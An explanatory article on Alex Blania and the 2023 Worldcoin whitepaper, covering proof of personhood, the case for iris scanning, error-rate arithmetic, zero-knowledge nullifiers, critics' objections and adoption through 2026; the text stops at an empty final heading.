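# Alex Blania and the 2023 Worldcoin Whitepaper

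## The whitepaper, its authors and the parts of Worldcoin

Worldcoin is an identity and cryptocurrency project whose founders want anyone, anywhere, to be able to prove online, without giving a name, that they are a real person with only one account. People join by letting a device photograph their irises, and where the law allows, they receive a digital currency for joining. The project left its test phase on 24 July 2023 and published a whitepaper the same day, the document in which a cryptocurrency project explains its design and the reasons for it. Two of the three founders, Alex Blania and Sam Altman (2023), marked the launch with *Introducing Worldcoin*, a letter of four short paragraphs about what they hoped the project would do. The Worldcoin Foundation announced in a press release, *Worldcoin Project Launches*, that millions of people who had joined during the test phase could now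 receive their tokens, that developers could build on the system, and that scanning would spread to more than 35 cities in 20 countries.

Users interact with four parts of the project. The Orb is a device that photographs a person's irises and checks that the person is alive and physically present. World ID is the credential the person gets after this check. WLD, the Worldcoin token, is the currency. World App is a phone app that holds the credential and the currency, and at launch it was the only app that did.

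Three organisations were responsible for these parts in 2023. The Worldcoin Foundation, a non-profit in the Cayman Islands, describes itself in the press release as the "initial steward" of the protocol, the shared rules and software on which World ID and the token run. Its subsidiary, World Assets Ltd., created the tokens. Tools for Humanity, a private company, built the Orb and operates World App. News reports don't always distinguish between the three. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024), for instance, describes Blania as chief executive of the whole project, while the Foundation's release describes him as chief executive of Tools for Humanity.

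### Blania and the authorship of the whitepaper

Blania studied physics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany and then did research at Caltech, partly on machine learning for quantum physics. In October 2019 Altman and Max Novendstern wrote to him about a plan for a worldwide financial and identity network that would include a basic income. He left Caltech to found Tools for Humanity with them and took charge of the hardware. In 2020 he returned to Germany and hired a team to assemble Orbs in Erlangen. By the summer of 2021 the team was testing a prototype in the field. Altman, better known as the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also chairs Tools for Humanity, according to IAPP's *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology* (2025).

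Blania signed the letter with Altman, but he did not sign the whitepaper, whose introduction has no byline and presents the text as the project's reasoning. The closest thing to a statement of authorship is a footnote in a second version of the launch announcement, the Worldcoin Foundation's *Worldcoin project launches*. The footnote makes World Assets Ltd. "solely responsible" for the documentation at the whitepaper's address, and states that no authority in the British Virgin Islands, the European Union or elsewhere had reviewed or approved it. This establishes who is legally responsible for the text but not who drafted each chapter, and Blania may well have written parts of it. The whitepaper is evidence of what the project held in 2023, but it would be a mistake to quote it as Blania's own words.

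Blania and Altman write of a network "owned by everyone" that could "drastically" increase economic opportunity. The matching lines of the whitepaper have "owned by the majority of humanity" and "considerably" instead. Those lines survive in an older copy, WorldDAO's *Introducing Worldcoin*.

In the press release, Blania declares that the need for proof of personhood is "no longer a topic of serious debate", and that the open question is whether the available solutions can be private, decentralised and open to all. The whitepaper lists the same need first among its "core assumptions". The other two are that a token can give everyone in the network a reason to bring in real people, and that custom biometric hardware is the most reliable way to issue proof of personhood worldwide. The whitepaper's case is easier to test because it presents the need as an assumption, for which readers can ask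 for evidence.

### What the letter hopes for

In the letter, Blania and Altman write that if the project succeeds, it could widen people's economic opportunities, give them a dependable way to tell humans from AI online without losing privacy, make global democratic decisions possible, and "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI". UBI, or universal basic income, is a regular, unconditional payment to every person.

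The democratic aim and the income aim both need a list on which each person appears exactly once, because people who could vote or collect payments many times would undermine the vote or drain the fund. The letter offers only this list toward the income aim. Blania and Altman do not explain who would pay or how the profits of AI companies would reach the recipients, and they hedge this aim more heavily than the others.

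Cryptocurrency projects mostly make decisions by one token, one vote, which favours whoever can buy the most tokens. The Worldcoin Whitepaper proposes using World ID to count people instead of tokens. Its contributors extend the idea to the governance of the internet and AI, arguing that AI will benefit everyone only if everyone has a part in governing it.

In the letter, Blania and Altman call Worldcoin "an attempt at global scale alignment", a phrase that Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Crypto Project Officially Launches* quoted near the top of its report. They hope to align people's interests so that the gains from AI do not stay with a few. Their next sentence calls finding ways to "broadly share the coming technological prosperity" a critical challenge of our time. The whitepaper uses the word in much the same way when its contributors write of "aligning the incentives" of everyone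 in the network. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Readers could take the phrase in that sense because Altman heads OpenAI, but the letter contains nothing about how to train or test a model.

### Proof of personhood

The central term in the whitepaper is proof of personhood, which "refers to establishing an individual is both human and unique". Here, "unique" means that the person has no other account in the same system.

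In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many by opening many accounts. Suppose an online community votes on a proposal to pay its shared fund to one person. Six hundred members vote against it, but that person controls a thousand accounts and uses them all to vote in favour. The proposal passes by 1,000 to 600, although only one person supports it.

Some voting methods are even more vulnerable to one person holding many accounts. The whitepaper names quadratic voting as a possible use of World ID. A voter who wants *n* votes on a question spends *n*² credits, so people can express a strong preference, but each additional vote takes more credits than the last. An honest member needs 1,000,000 credits to cast 1,000 votes, while an operator with 1,000 accounts can cast one vote from each and spend only 1,000 credits in total. The method only works if the community can tell that the thousand accounts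 have one owner.

Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a critical essay on the project, describes this problem as a long-standing concern among cryptocurrency developers, who want to stop one person from running several identities while still letting people stay anonymous. The essay counts Worldcoin as one of several attempts to solve it, alongside an older project called Proof of Humanity.

It helps to keep three questions apart:

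- Is this a human? A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites set to keep out automated programs, tries to answer this, and the whitepaper's contributors point out that AI models can now solve such puzzles.
- Is this human new here? The operator with a thousand accounts is human and could pass any test of humanity a thousand times. Only a check against everyone who has already joined would stop the second account.
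- Who is this human? A bank asks this when it wants a passport and an address.

Proof of personhood establishes that someone is a real and unique person, but not who they are. The press often called World ID a "digital passport", as the project itself did, but a passport mainly shows who its holder is. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* corrects the comparison, explaining that World ID establishes that the user is "a unique and real person" and is not meant to reveal which one.

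A check at sign-up also can't ensure that the person who later uses a credential is the person who earned it. The operator in the example could pay a thousand people to visit an Orb and hand over their World IDs. The whitepaper's term for the missing property is "personbound", meaning that only the person who received a World ID should be able to use it. WorldDAO's *World ID*, an older copy of the relevant passage, says that World ID "aspires" to this, so in 2023 it was a design goal that the project did not claim to have achieved.

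### From the app to a World ID

Suppose a user in Mexico City, one of thirteen cities on the launch list, downloads World App in the summer of 2023. The whitepaper's contributors designed the app for cryptocurrency beginners, according to WorldDAO's *Architecture Overview*. The app creates a World ID on her phone, but the ID does not yet prove anything. Worldcoin's *World ID FAQs* explains that full verification requires visiting an Orb in person. She finds a nearby Orb through the app and books a time. A local business probably runs it, since the project relies on independent Orb Operators for most of its devices. The Orb uses sensors for several kinds of light to check that a live person is in front of it, and it photographs her irises. The system then compares her irises with those of everyone who has already joined. If it finds no match, her World ID becomes "Orb-verified". The Orb deletes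 the images unless she has agreed to let the project keep them. She can now claim her WLD in the app and show any website that accepts World ID that she is a unique human without giving her name.

New York was also on the launch list, but a resident who made the same visit there would leave with a World ID and no tokens, because the Foundation did not offer WLD to residents of the United States. Blania and Altman write in the letter that they hope for clearer rules in the country "so more people can benefit from both". Weiss (2025), in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, reported the American launch, tokens included, on 30 April 2025, almost two years later.

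### A document that keeps changing

The 2023 Worldcoin Whitepaper describes itself in its introduction as a "dynamic Whitepaper" that covers the project's current state, roadmap and reasoning. A 2025 revision differs from the launch text in vocabulary and in parts of the design, so a quotation from the whitepaper needs a date.

Two separate copies of the older introduction have the same wording. One is the WorldDAO copy, and the other is in a blog post, *Worldcoin Biometric Id System For Crypto Currency*, whose author pasted it beside news of the token's price in the first days of trading. Together they are good evidence of what readers saw in July 2023. Comparing them with the 2025 revision also reveals some quiet edits. For example, the older World ID passage contains a promise that it "should always be possible" to regain a lost or stolen World ID, and that sentence is missing from the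 revised passage.

These are the main changes since launch:

- Worldcoin became World, or World Network, on 17 October 2024. In the statement that Dolor (2024), in *Sam Altman's Identity-Focused Crypto Project Rebrands to World Network*, quotes, the project explained that the old name "no longer encapsulates the mission". Axios' *Altman's new World* (2024) read the change as a step away from cryptocurrency and towards identity. The token is still called Worldcoin.
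- "Proof of personhood" gave way to "proof of human". The October 2024 statement already has the new term, and in a summary of its products World (2025) describes World ID as "an anonymous proof of human". The meaning is the same, a human who is unique in the system.
- In May 2024 the Foundation changed how it stores iris codes, the strings of bits that the system computes from each iris and uses for comparison. The new method, secure multi-party computation, splits each code among several parties so that no single one of them holds it whole. The project reported that it deleted the old codes after the move.
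- People who have not visited an Orb can now hold a lesser credential. Invezz's *Worldcoin introduces new Orb and advanced verifications* (2024) describes how World ID 3.0 lets them store passport data in World App and prove their nationality or age. The 2023 text had left room for "other credentials". The Orb has kept its place all the same: when World released a separate World ID app in October 2026 with three types of proof, the one it calls Proof of Human still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.
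- The 2025 revision includes a plan for applications to pay fees when they use World ID, which would give the network an income other than the token.

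## The argument that AI makes iris-based proof of personhood necessary

The whitepaper's contributors start from what AI can do and end at a custom-built iris scanner. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. AI models can pass CAPTCHAs and write like people.
2. Online services therefore need proof that each account belongs to a unique human.
3. A worldwide scheme for providing that proof must be inclusive, fraud-resistant, person-bound, decentralised and private.
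4. Only iris biometrics meets these requirements.
5. Phones and existing iris scanners are inadequate, so the scheme needs a new device.

The claim about AI has held up well. The argument that proof of personhood requires the Orb is weaker, because it depends on how strictly one applies the five requirements and whether one also applies them to the Orb.

### AI that passes for a person

Blania told Blockworks (*Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*) that proving humanness would become a "major topic" because of agents that "can behave like humans". Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, objected in the launch week that the project relied on the "questionable idea" that highly sophisticated, perhaps even human-level, AI was imminent. But the premise requires only software that can get through a website as a person would, which is much less than human-level AI and now exists.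 In a 2026 demonstration described in Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) found an online shop, applied a discount and completed the orders.

A harder problem is that few fraudsters seemed to be using deepfakes in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain that Worldcoin builds on, talked to the teams behind Worldcoin and its older rival Proof of Humanity. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, a long assessment of Worldcoin published on its launch day, Buterin (2023) reported that neither was yet seeing many deepfake attacks, because fraudsters could simply pay low-wage workers to sign up.

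The 2023 whitepaper acknowledges, in wording that survives in WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* ("PoP" is proof of personhood), that CAPTCHAs could never have stopped an operator with a thousand accounts. Much of the case for checking uniqueness therefore predates language models. AI makes the accounts cheaper to run, because a model can now write the posts that once required people. The whitepaper is also modest about what a remedy can achieve, using "AI-safe" to mean hard for AI models, which allows that a model may eventually succeed.

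### What the proof tells a service

Suppose a verified person lets a language model write every post on her account. Her World ID is still valid, and a forum that requires it gets a sound proof. But the proof shows only that a human enrolled, so it is of little help to a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the posts.

Blania accepted this limit in a conversation with Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, at the OpenAI Forum's last in-person event of 2023. The founder of an agent company asked how World ID would work for someone who wants an agent to order food, and Blania answered that it "gives a cap to how many bots or agents you can deploy". He expected agents to support people in nearly everything they do, and did not want World ID to stand in the way.

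The second premise is therefore a claim about quantity. The forum may still fill up with machine-written text, but one operator can no longer post it from a thousand accounts. That limit is quite useful for votes, free trials and concert tickets, but it falls short of the hope expressed in the launch letter of telling humans from AI.

A service could limit accounts more simply by charging for them. In the Blockworks interview, Blania called Elon Musk's version of this, eight dollars a month on Twitter, "a terrible solution". One problem, according to Buterin, is that a price high enough to deter attackers is sometimes too high for legitimate users with low incomes.

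White doubted that many institutions would want this particular proof. Banks and the parties to a contract need to know which person they are dealing with, but World ID was built to conceal that. Many governments already have identity systems, some biometric, such as India's Aadhaar.

She also accused Worldcoin of changing the problem it claimed to solve. Its founders, she said, first talked mostly about redistributing wealth, then about bringing new users into cryptocurrency and solving its Sybil problem, and turned to AI once it was in fashion. Blania's own history of the project, in the OpenAI conversation, partly supports her account. He said it began with the ideas that everyone should share in the wealth from advanced AI and that decentralised finance should reach billions of people. The founders wanted to use a token to attract users, but found that they needed proof of personhood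 to stop one person from joining many times. In his account, AI was part of the project from the start, but as a source of wealth, and he mentioned bots as another application of proof of personhood.

White accuses Altman of "selling the antidote to the poison he is, coincidentally, also selling". He does have a conflict of interest, and in the same conversation Blania named identity verification in OpenAI's services as a possible partnership between the two companies. But OpenAI is one of many AI developers, and a website overrun by bots has the same problem whoever made the models. White's accusation is a good reason to want evidence of demand from outside Altman's companies, and such evidence is available for 2026.

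### Five requirements, from two places

The Worldcoin Whitepaper, in the WorldDAO copy, defines the requirements for proof of personhood. An inclusive scheme is open to everyone regardless of nationality, race, gender or means, and can tell billions of people apart. A fraud-resistant scheme prevents duplicates by detecting whether a person has registered before. A person-bound credential stays with its owner, who can recover it even after losing all their information. Decentralisation means no single entity controls the issuing of credentials, and privacy means users share as little data as possible and control what they share.

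The Worldcoin Whitepaper derives the first three requirements from the purpose of proof of personhood, and decentralisation and privacy from "the values inherent to the Worldcoin project". A government that wants to pay each citizen one benefit may care about privacy, but has no obvious reason to want an issuer outside its control. A dating service in one country does not need to tell billions of people apart. The requirements describe a single credential for the whole world, and anyone content with several local ones can reject the third premise without denying that bots are a problem.

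Blania told OpenAI's audience that if proof of personhood becomes as important as he expects, there is no reason to trust governments not to attack the system for geopolitical ends. He conceded to Blockworks that one could probably rely on some governments, but said "the question is then still if you should."

### How the whitepaper eliminates the alternatives

In a December 2023 conversation reported in The Block's *How blockchain can help solve proof of personhood* (2023), Blania named government identity checks, webs of trust and biometrics as three routes to proof of personhood. He told the OpenAI audience that his team had implemented all the options. The whitepaper goes through a longer list.

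Email addresses, phone numbers and social media profiles do not work as proof of personhood, because a person can have several of each and can give them to someone else. Platforms try to detect duplicates from account activity, but the Worldcoin Whitepaper argues that such methods fail when there is enough money to be made, and cites large attacks on established financial companies.

Over half of the world's population has no official ID that a service can verify digitally, according to the whitepaper. Blania put the share at 45 per cent. On either figure, relying on official ID would exclude billions of people. Documents are also a poor test of uniqueness, because people get new numbers when they renew them, people move house, and no global system links one country's papers to another's. Forgers also sell fakes, and officials can be corrupt.

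The best version of this method uses a passport with a chip. The holder's phone reads the chip, checks the issuing state's digital signature and submits only a hash, a short string computed from the data, so the service never sees the document. The Worldcoin Whitepaper accepts that this solves the privacy problem. Its main objection is that too few people have such documents.

In a **web of trust**, existing members vouch for newcomers. In Proof of Humanity, as Buterin explains, an applicant uploads a video, pays a deposit and finds a member to vouch for them. Anyone may then challenge the application, and an online court decides whether the applicant loses the deposit. The whitepaper objects that people make mistakes, that not everyone can afford a deposit, that the videos expose applicants' faces, and that deepfakes could fool members.

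**Social graphs.** A program can also infer who is real from the pattern of relationships between accounts, on the theory that one person would struggle to build a second, equally rich set of relationships. The Worldcoin Whitepaper argues that such networks grow slowly and that AI will soon be able to build convincing profiles in bulk. Blania had discussed the idea with teams at large social networks and concluded that these systems are "very easy to break" once money is involved.

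**Other biometrics**
Fingerprints wear down, and a person can alter them with cuts. Using all ten fingers doesn't help enough, because a fraudster could combine prints from different people. DNA may be accurate enough, but sequencing it is expensive and reveals far more about a person than the system needs. It is also hard to check that a DNA sample comes from someone present and alive.

Faces are the closest alternative to irises, since people already unlock their phones with them. But a phone compares the face in front of it only with the owner's stored template, while a uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everybody who has joined. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and *N* people have joined, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, assuming that the comparisons are independent. A system that makes one false match in 50 billion comparisons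 would refuse one honest newcomer in 50,000 when it has a million members, and about 15 per cent of them when it has eight billion.

Blania overstated this growth when he called it "exponential" in the OpenAI conversation. As long as the risk is small, it rises in proportion to the number of members. The conclusion still holds. The whitepaper estimates that, at a scale of billions, face recognition would reject over ten per cent of legitimate newcomers even under optimal conditions, and that iris recognition is accurate enough to avoid this.

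Blania described biometrics to Blockworks as "a painful insight" for a team with a background in cryptography and privacy. The Worldcoin Whitepaper makes a persuasive case against using faces and fingerprints. It is less fair to non-biometric methods, because it judges them by their present defects and irises by their potential. It says biometric systems can protect privacy "if implemented properly". It counts the people who have no digital ID but doesn't, in the same comparison, count the people who have no Orb nearby.

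White pointed out that birth defects, surgery and disease leave some people without an iris that a device can scan. When a member of the OpenAI audience asked about disability, Blania said that the problem affects a very small share of people and that the project had not yet addressed it. The only solution he could see was to give some trusted humans a supply of World IDs to hand out, which would be a form of vouching.

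### Buterin's comparison

Buterin compared three kinds of scheme and found "no ideal form" of proof of personhood. Two of the three use biometrics, one on an ordinary phone or computer and the other on a specialized device like the Orb.

| Scheme | Privacy | Ease of joining at scale | Decentralisation | Resistance to fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if well run |
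| Biometrics, ordinary hardware | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics, specialised hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

These ratings are one well-informed person's judgement, but they count against the fourth premise. Worldcoin's approach gets its lowest mark on decentralisation, one of the whitepaper's own requirements. Blania told the OpenAI audience that the iris codes still went to a centralised server, and that decentralising the system involved at least two unsolved research problems.

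Social graphs rate higher in the table than in the whitepaper. Buterin largely agrees with their supporters that social graphs need no special hardware, collect no biometric data and can give a graded score, whereas a biometric check gives a yes or no that could shut someone out completely. He also sees drawbacks that the whitepaper doesn't stress. A newcomer must know an existing member, which could exclude whole regions, and a rich, well-connected person could get friends to vouch for several identities.

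He proposes combining the methods. A social graph that starts with a few hundred friends of the founders will probably miss much of the world, but one that starts with tens of millions of people who have passed a biometric check "could actually work", and could take over more of the job with time. Blania said he agreed in principle and had people working on it, but was more pessimistic because agents could build a reputation very quickly. This objection seems right for reputations earned by posting online. It is less convincing if members vouch only for people they have met in person, though fraudsters could still pay them to lie.

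The market research firm Forrester was more critical. Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You’re A Real Person* accepts the need for proof of personhood in its title but argues that Worldcoin "raises more issues than it solves". Its analysts expected states to refuse World ID as a substitute for national digital identities, and thought the link to a cryptocurrency would put others off. They cite Buterin as explaining why Worldcoin isn't the answer, but this overstates his criticism, since he wanted specialised biometrics as one part of a mixture of approaches.

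Forrester also objects that iris scans wrongly reject people who have drunk too much or slept too little. This would matter if people had to scan an iris at every login. But an Orb scan checks for duplicates, so a failure to recognise someone instead lets them register twice.

### Why a new device

Blania said in the OpenAI conversation that building hardware was "the last thing we planned to do". By then the project had spent three and a half years and a quarter of a billion dollars on the problem. Buterin supports the security half of the fifth premise. He argues that specialised hardware is harder to fool than an ordinary phone, which is harder to fool than software that checks pictures sent remotely. He thought biometric schemes on ordinary hardware had perhaps another one or two years before fakes overwhelmed them.

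Blania reported that testers had tried to fool the Orb with mannequins and animal eyes. He said real-world attempts, such as showing it dogs, were cruder than he had expected. He expected attacks to improve as the credential became more valuable, so the early record isn't strong evidence that the device will resist them.

One objection to this argument is that many people could not join Worldcoin. White counted 346 Orbs at launch, or one for every 23 million people, and Forrester's analysts warned that any sensor missing from ordinary phones would struggle. Blania's target was 50,000 Orbs, which would still be only one for about every 160,000 people. Users also need a smartphone, and White estimated that 66 per cent of the world's population had one. A scheme that a third of humanity could not join would also fail the standard the whitepaper applies to official ID. Worldcoin's defenders can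 reply that smartphones are spreading and that the project can build more Orbs but can't make governments issue better documents.

The project has since readmitted some of the rejected methods. It now accepts a selfie as well as credentials based on official documents, and each company chooses which level it requires, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* gives the project's own ranking, with the selfie lowest and the Orb highest. The argument for the Orb was always about a worldwide check for duplicates, and many customers evidently need something weaker.

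### Who was using it in 2026

Axios reported that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, some 1.1 million of them in North America. The total is roughly 0.2 per cent of humanity, far short of the billions in the whitepaper. The list of companies is more impressive, though their commitments varied widely.

Tinder, one of the firmest cases of adoption, tried World ID in Japan in 2025 and extended it to the United States and other selected markets in April 2026. Users who verify at an Orb get a badge and, for a limited time, five free promotions of their profile. Docusign, the electronic signature company, was only testing World ID that April, according to Axios. Zoom had announced an integration, and FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reported in October that the integration had become generally available.

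Biometric Update listed a tour by Bruno Mars and Anderson .Paak among those that would reserve tickets for verified humans, but in a press release the following week, World denied having any business relationship with Mars or his tour. Thirty Seconds to Mars did commit to a trial, on a tour planned for 2027.

Blania presented "World ID for banking and finance" at a trade conference in Las Vegas on 19 October 2026. It packages the existing World ID app, Zoom integration and toolkit for AI agents. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) named Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as adopters, which will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. Both are investment firms, and VanEck had been testing an office Orb since April. Bain Capital is also a less independent customer than it looks, because its cryptocurrency arm joined a funding round for Worldcoin in May 2023, as Citation Needed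 noted at the time.

These customers show that there is demand, but some of them want more than anonymous uniqueness. Zoom's check compares a signed image from the person's original Orb visit, a live selfie from their phone, and the video frame that the other participants see. If they match, World says, the caller is "the real, verified human who is expected". At the April launch event, a demonstration featuring a deepfaked Blania ended with the real Blania verifying himself by selfie from a hospital bed. A company that fears a fake executive on a video call needs to know that the caller is the right person. Identity was deliberately left out of the 2023 definition of proof of personhood, and White had argued that high-stakes uses would need it.

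### Proofs that an agent can carry

In March 2026 the project released AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* calls the result a "human-backed agent", which can prove that a unique person stands behind it without revealing who. According to the documentation of Browserbase, a company that supplies web browsers to agents, the person verifies at an Orb, then registers a cryptocurrency wallet's address in a public registry called AgentBook. An agent that uses this wallet can pay for a service and show that it has a human backer.

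The hat sale that Unchained reported tested this system. The project offered 500 hats, one to each verified human, and let agents buy them. Creating extra agents did not entitle a person to extra hats. An engineer at the World Foundation told DL Research that the purpose was to let platforms set limits for each human "even when agents are performing transactions on someone's behalf".

Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, wrote that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity". The distinction World ID draws has certainly changed since the launch letter. A website that receives a valid proof may now be dealing with a person or a program, and World ID separates automated activity that counts against a person's limit from automated activity that counts against no one's. But Blania described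 this cap on agents in 2023, so the change looks more like the development of an old idea than a reversal.

A bank would need more than a cap. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, calls for ways to explicitly delegate authority to agents and openly identify them as AI. Proof that a unique human is behind an agent does not show whether that human approved a particular transfer. Another World product comes closer. With the software company Vercel, it lets developers add a step where an automated process waits for a verified human before continuing, and it keeps a record of the check.

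## How the Orb tells people apart and World ID conceals who they are

When someone signs up, the Orb and the servers behind it compare iris codes to detect whether that person has joined before. Each time the person later uses World ID, it relies on a zero-knowledge proof to keep websites from recognising them. The two techniques need separate assessments because they serve different purposes.

### Photographing a live eye

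The Orb films the person with a wide-angle camera, and a neural network locates the eyes. A movable mirror then points a telephoto camera at each iris. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, an older copy of the whitepaper's hardware chapter, the designers chose near-infrared light because brown irises reflect little visible light and because reflections on the surface of the eye spoil ordinary photographs.

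Other sensors check that the person is real. One camera measures depth and another measures heat, so a printed photograph should register as flat on the first and cold on the second. These checks matter more for the Orb than for a phone's face unlock. A thief has to imitate the phone's owner, but someone who wants a second World ID could use any convincing fake eye that doesn't match a person who has already joined.

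The Orb computes the iris code itself and signs it with a key in a secure chip, so the server can reject codes that someone made up on a laptop.

### Turning an iris into a code

The method goes back to John Daugman, who developed iris recognition in 1993. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* describes the steps:

1. A neural network labels every pixel of the photograph as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on.
2. Software unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out most of the effect of a wide pupil, a tilted head or a different distance from the camera.
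3. Small wave-shaped filters, called Gabor filters, pass over the rectangle. At each point on a grid the software records two bits for the phase of the response, which depends on where the light and dark bands of the texture lie. It ignores the strength of the response, because lighting and contrast affect it.

Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) report in *Large-Scale MPC* that the project's codes are 12,800 bits long. Each code comes with a mask that marks the bits to ignore, such as those from areas where an eyelash covered the iris.

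The server compares two codes by the share of usable bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in half their bits on average, as two series of coin tosses would. Because people tilt their heads, the system tries 31 small rotations of the newcomer's code and keeps the closest match, which lowers the average for different eyes to about 0.45. Codes from two photographs of the same eye usually differ in less than 0.3 of their bits, with a median of 0.08 within one visit and 0.2 between visits, which are often weeks apart.

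Out of 10,000 usable bits, a stranger's code typically differs from a stored code in 4,500, while a returning member's differs from their own stored code in 2,000. The system sets a threshold between the two ranges and treats any difference below it as a match.

### False matches and missed duplicates

A false match rate of one in a million is good enough for unlocking a phone, which makes a single comparison. At the same rate, an Orb system with a billion members would wrongly reject almost every newcomer, because it compares each one with all existing members.

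If the false match rate is *p* and *N* people are enrolled, a newcomer's chance of being wrongly refused is about *Np*, as long as *Np* is small. This chance rises steadily from zero for the first person to about *Np* for the latest, so it averages about *Np*/2. The expected total number of wrongful refusals is therefore about *N*²*p*/2, which quadruples when enrollment doubles.

The whitepaper puts *p*, the chance that the system mistakes one person for another when comparing two people, at 1 in 40 trillion. With one billion members, the last person to enroll has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being wrongly refused, and about 12,500 people are wrongly refused in all. With eight billion, the chance is 1 in 5,000 and the total is about 800,000. These are small shares of the membership, but people who are wrongly refused can't change their irises to enroll.

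False non-matches don't become more likely as the project grows, because a repeat visitor can only match their own earlier code. Their rate depends heavily on how the system combines the two eyes. It could declare a match when either eye matches, or only when both do. An early and deliberately cautious estimate by the project assumed, for a single eye, a false match rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. If the two eyes err independently, the two rules work out as follows:

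| Rule | False match rate | Newcomer's risk, one million members | Newcomer's risk, one billion members | Share of duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye matches | 1 in 500,000 | 86% | Practically certain | 1 in 40,000 |
| Both eyes match | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The either-eye rule fails long before the project reaches a billion people, so the Worldcoin Whitepaper concludes that the project needs the both-eyes rule. Under that rule, however, a member can join again if the system fails to recognise even one of their eyes. If a million members each tried once to join again, about 10,000 would succeed, compared with 25 under the either-eye rule.

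A stricter algorithm can miss more duplicates. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC achieved a false match rate of 1 in 100 million in an American government test, but missed 4.5 per cent of genuine matches per eye. Under the both-eyes rule, it would miss nearly 9 per cent of duplicates.

It isn't entirely clear which rule the project finally adopted. Bloemen and colleagues describe checking both eyes as extra protection against missed duplicates, which fits an either-eye rule, but they do not explain how the system combines the two results.

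### The evidence for 1 in 40 trillion

The project tested its algorithm on 2.5 million pairs of iris images from 303 contributors and paid volunteers, and the algorithm classified every pair correctly. This is a good result, but it can't establish an error rate of 1 in 40 trillion.

When *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Even if all 2.5 million pairs had come from different people and been independent, the test would support only a rate below about 1 in 830,000, which is nearly 50 million times weaker than the claim. The pairs were not independent, however, because 303 people form only 45,753 distinct pairs, so the test compared the same people repeatedly.

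The whitepaper gives no derivation of the figure, but squaring another probability from the same chapter reproduces it. The chapter gives the chance that two different eyes differ in less than 0.38 of their bits as 1.6 in 10 million, and the square of that is about 1 in 39 trillion. If the claim comes from this calculation, it assumes the both-eyes rule and that a chance resemblance in one eye doesn't make a resemblance in the other more likely. The second assumption could easily be wrong. Half-closed eyes, for instance, would leave fewer usable bits on both sides and make chance agreement more likely in each.

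The single-eye figure is probably an extrapolation too, since 2.5 million comparisons are too few to measure such a rare event. It can't be based on treating every bit as an independent coin toss, because the codes have more than 10,000 bits, but the spread of distances WorldDAO gives for different eyes is about what a thousand independent tosses would produce.

The system may still perform well. The test found a wide gap between the distances for same and different eyes, though the contributors say they need larger and more diverse datasets. The live database is now much larger. If the roughly 18 million people who had signed up by April 2026 all enrolled at an Orb, their codes form about 160 trillion pairs, and the stated rate implies only about four wrongful refusals so far. But a match alone can't show whether someone is new or trying to join twice, so somebody would have to investigate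 the refusals.

### Proving membership without a name

World App creates a pair of keys before the user visits an Orb. The private key is a string of random bytes that stays on the phone. The public key is a hash of the private key, and nobody can feasibly recover the private key from it. The user shows the Orb a QR code containing the public key, and the Orb sends it to the server with the iris code. If the iris code is new, the server stores it and adds the public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain. Adding one key at a time could have cost more than $100 in fees, according to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, so the project adds them in batches.

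When a website later requests World ID, it supplies a context, such as the name of a poll. The app uses this to compute a nullifier, *H*(*s*, *c*), where *H* is a hash function, *s* the user's private key and *c* the context. The user's public key is *H*(*s*). The app then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows the private key behind some public key on the list and that the nullifier was computed correctly. The website also receives the nullifier and the user's message, such as a vote, but the proof doesn't reveal which public key on the list is the user's.

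Suppose Ana votes twice in a town's poll about a new park and once in a football club's poll about its shirts.

| Ana's action | What the organiser receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Votes yes in the town's poll | Valid proof, "yes", nullifier 4F81 | The town counts the vote |
| Votes no in the same poll | Valid proof, "no", nullifier 4F81 | The town rejects the vote |
| Votes for red in the club's poll | Valid proof, "red", nullifier B206 | The club counts the vote |

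The town learns that one member tried to vote both ways, but not who it was. The club sees a voter it hasn't seen before. If the two organisers compare their records, they can't tell from the proofs that 4F81 and B206 belong to the same person. The company that runs the sign-up server can't tell either, because it has Ana's public key but not the private key needed to compute her nullifiers.

This protection covers only the proof. If Ana gives both organisers her email address, they can use it to match her. The app also needs up-to-date data from the list to make a proof. It normally gets this by sending her public key to an indexing server, whose operator can then link the key to her internet address. The Worldcoin Whitepaper calls this a "minor breach of privacy" and suggests using an anonymity network to prevent it. Anyone can also run their own indexing server.

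### What the project keeps

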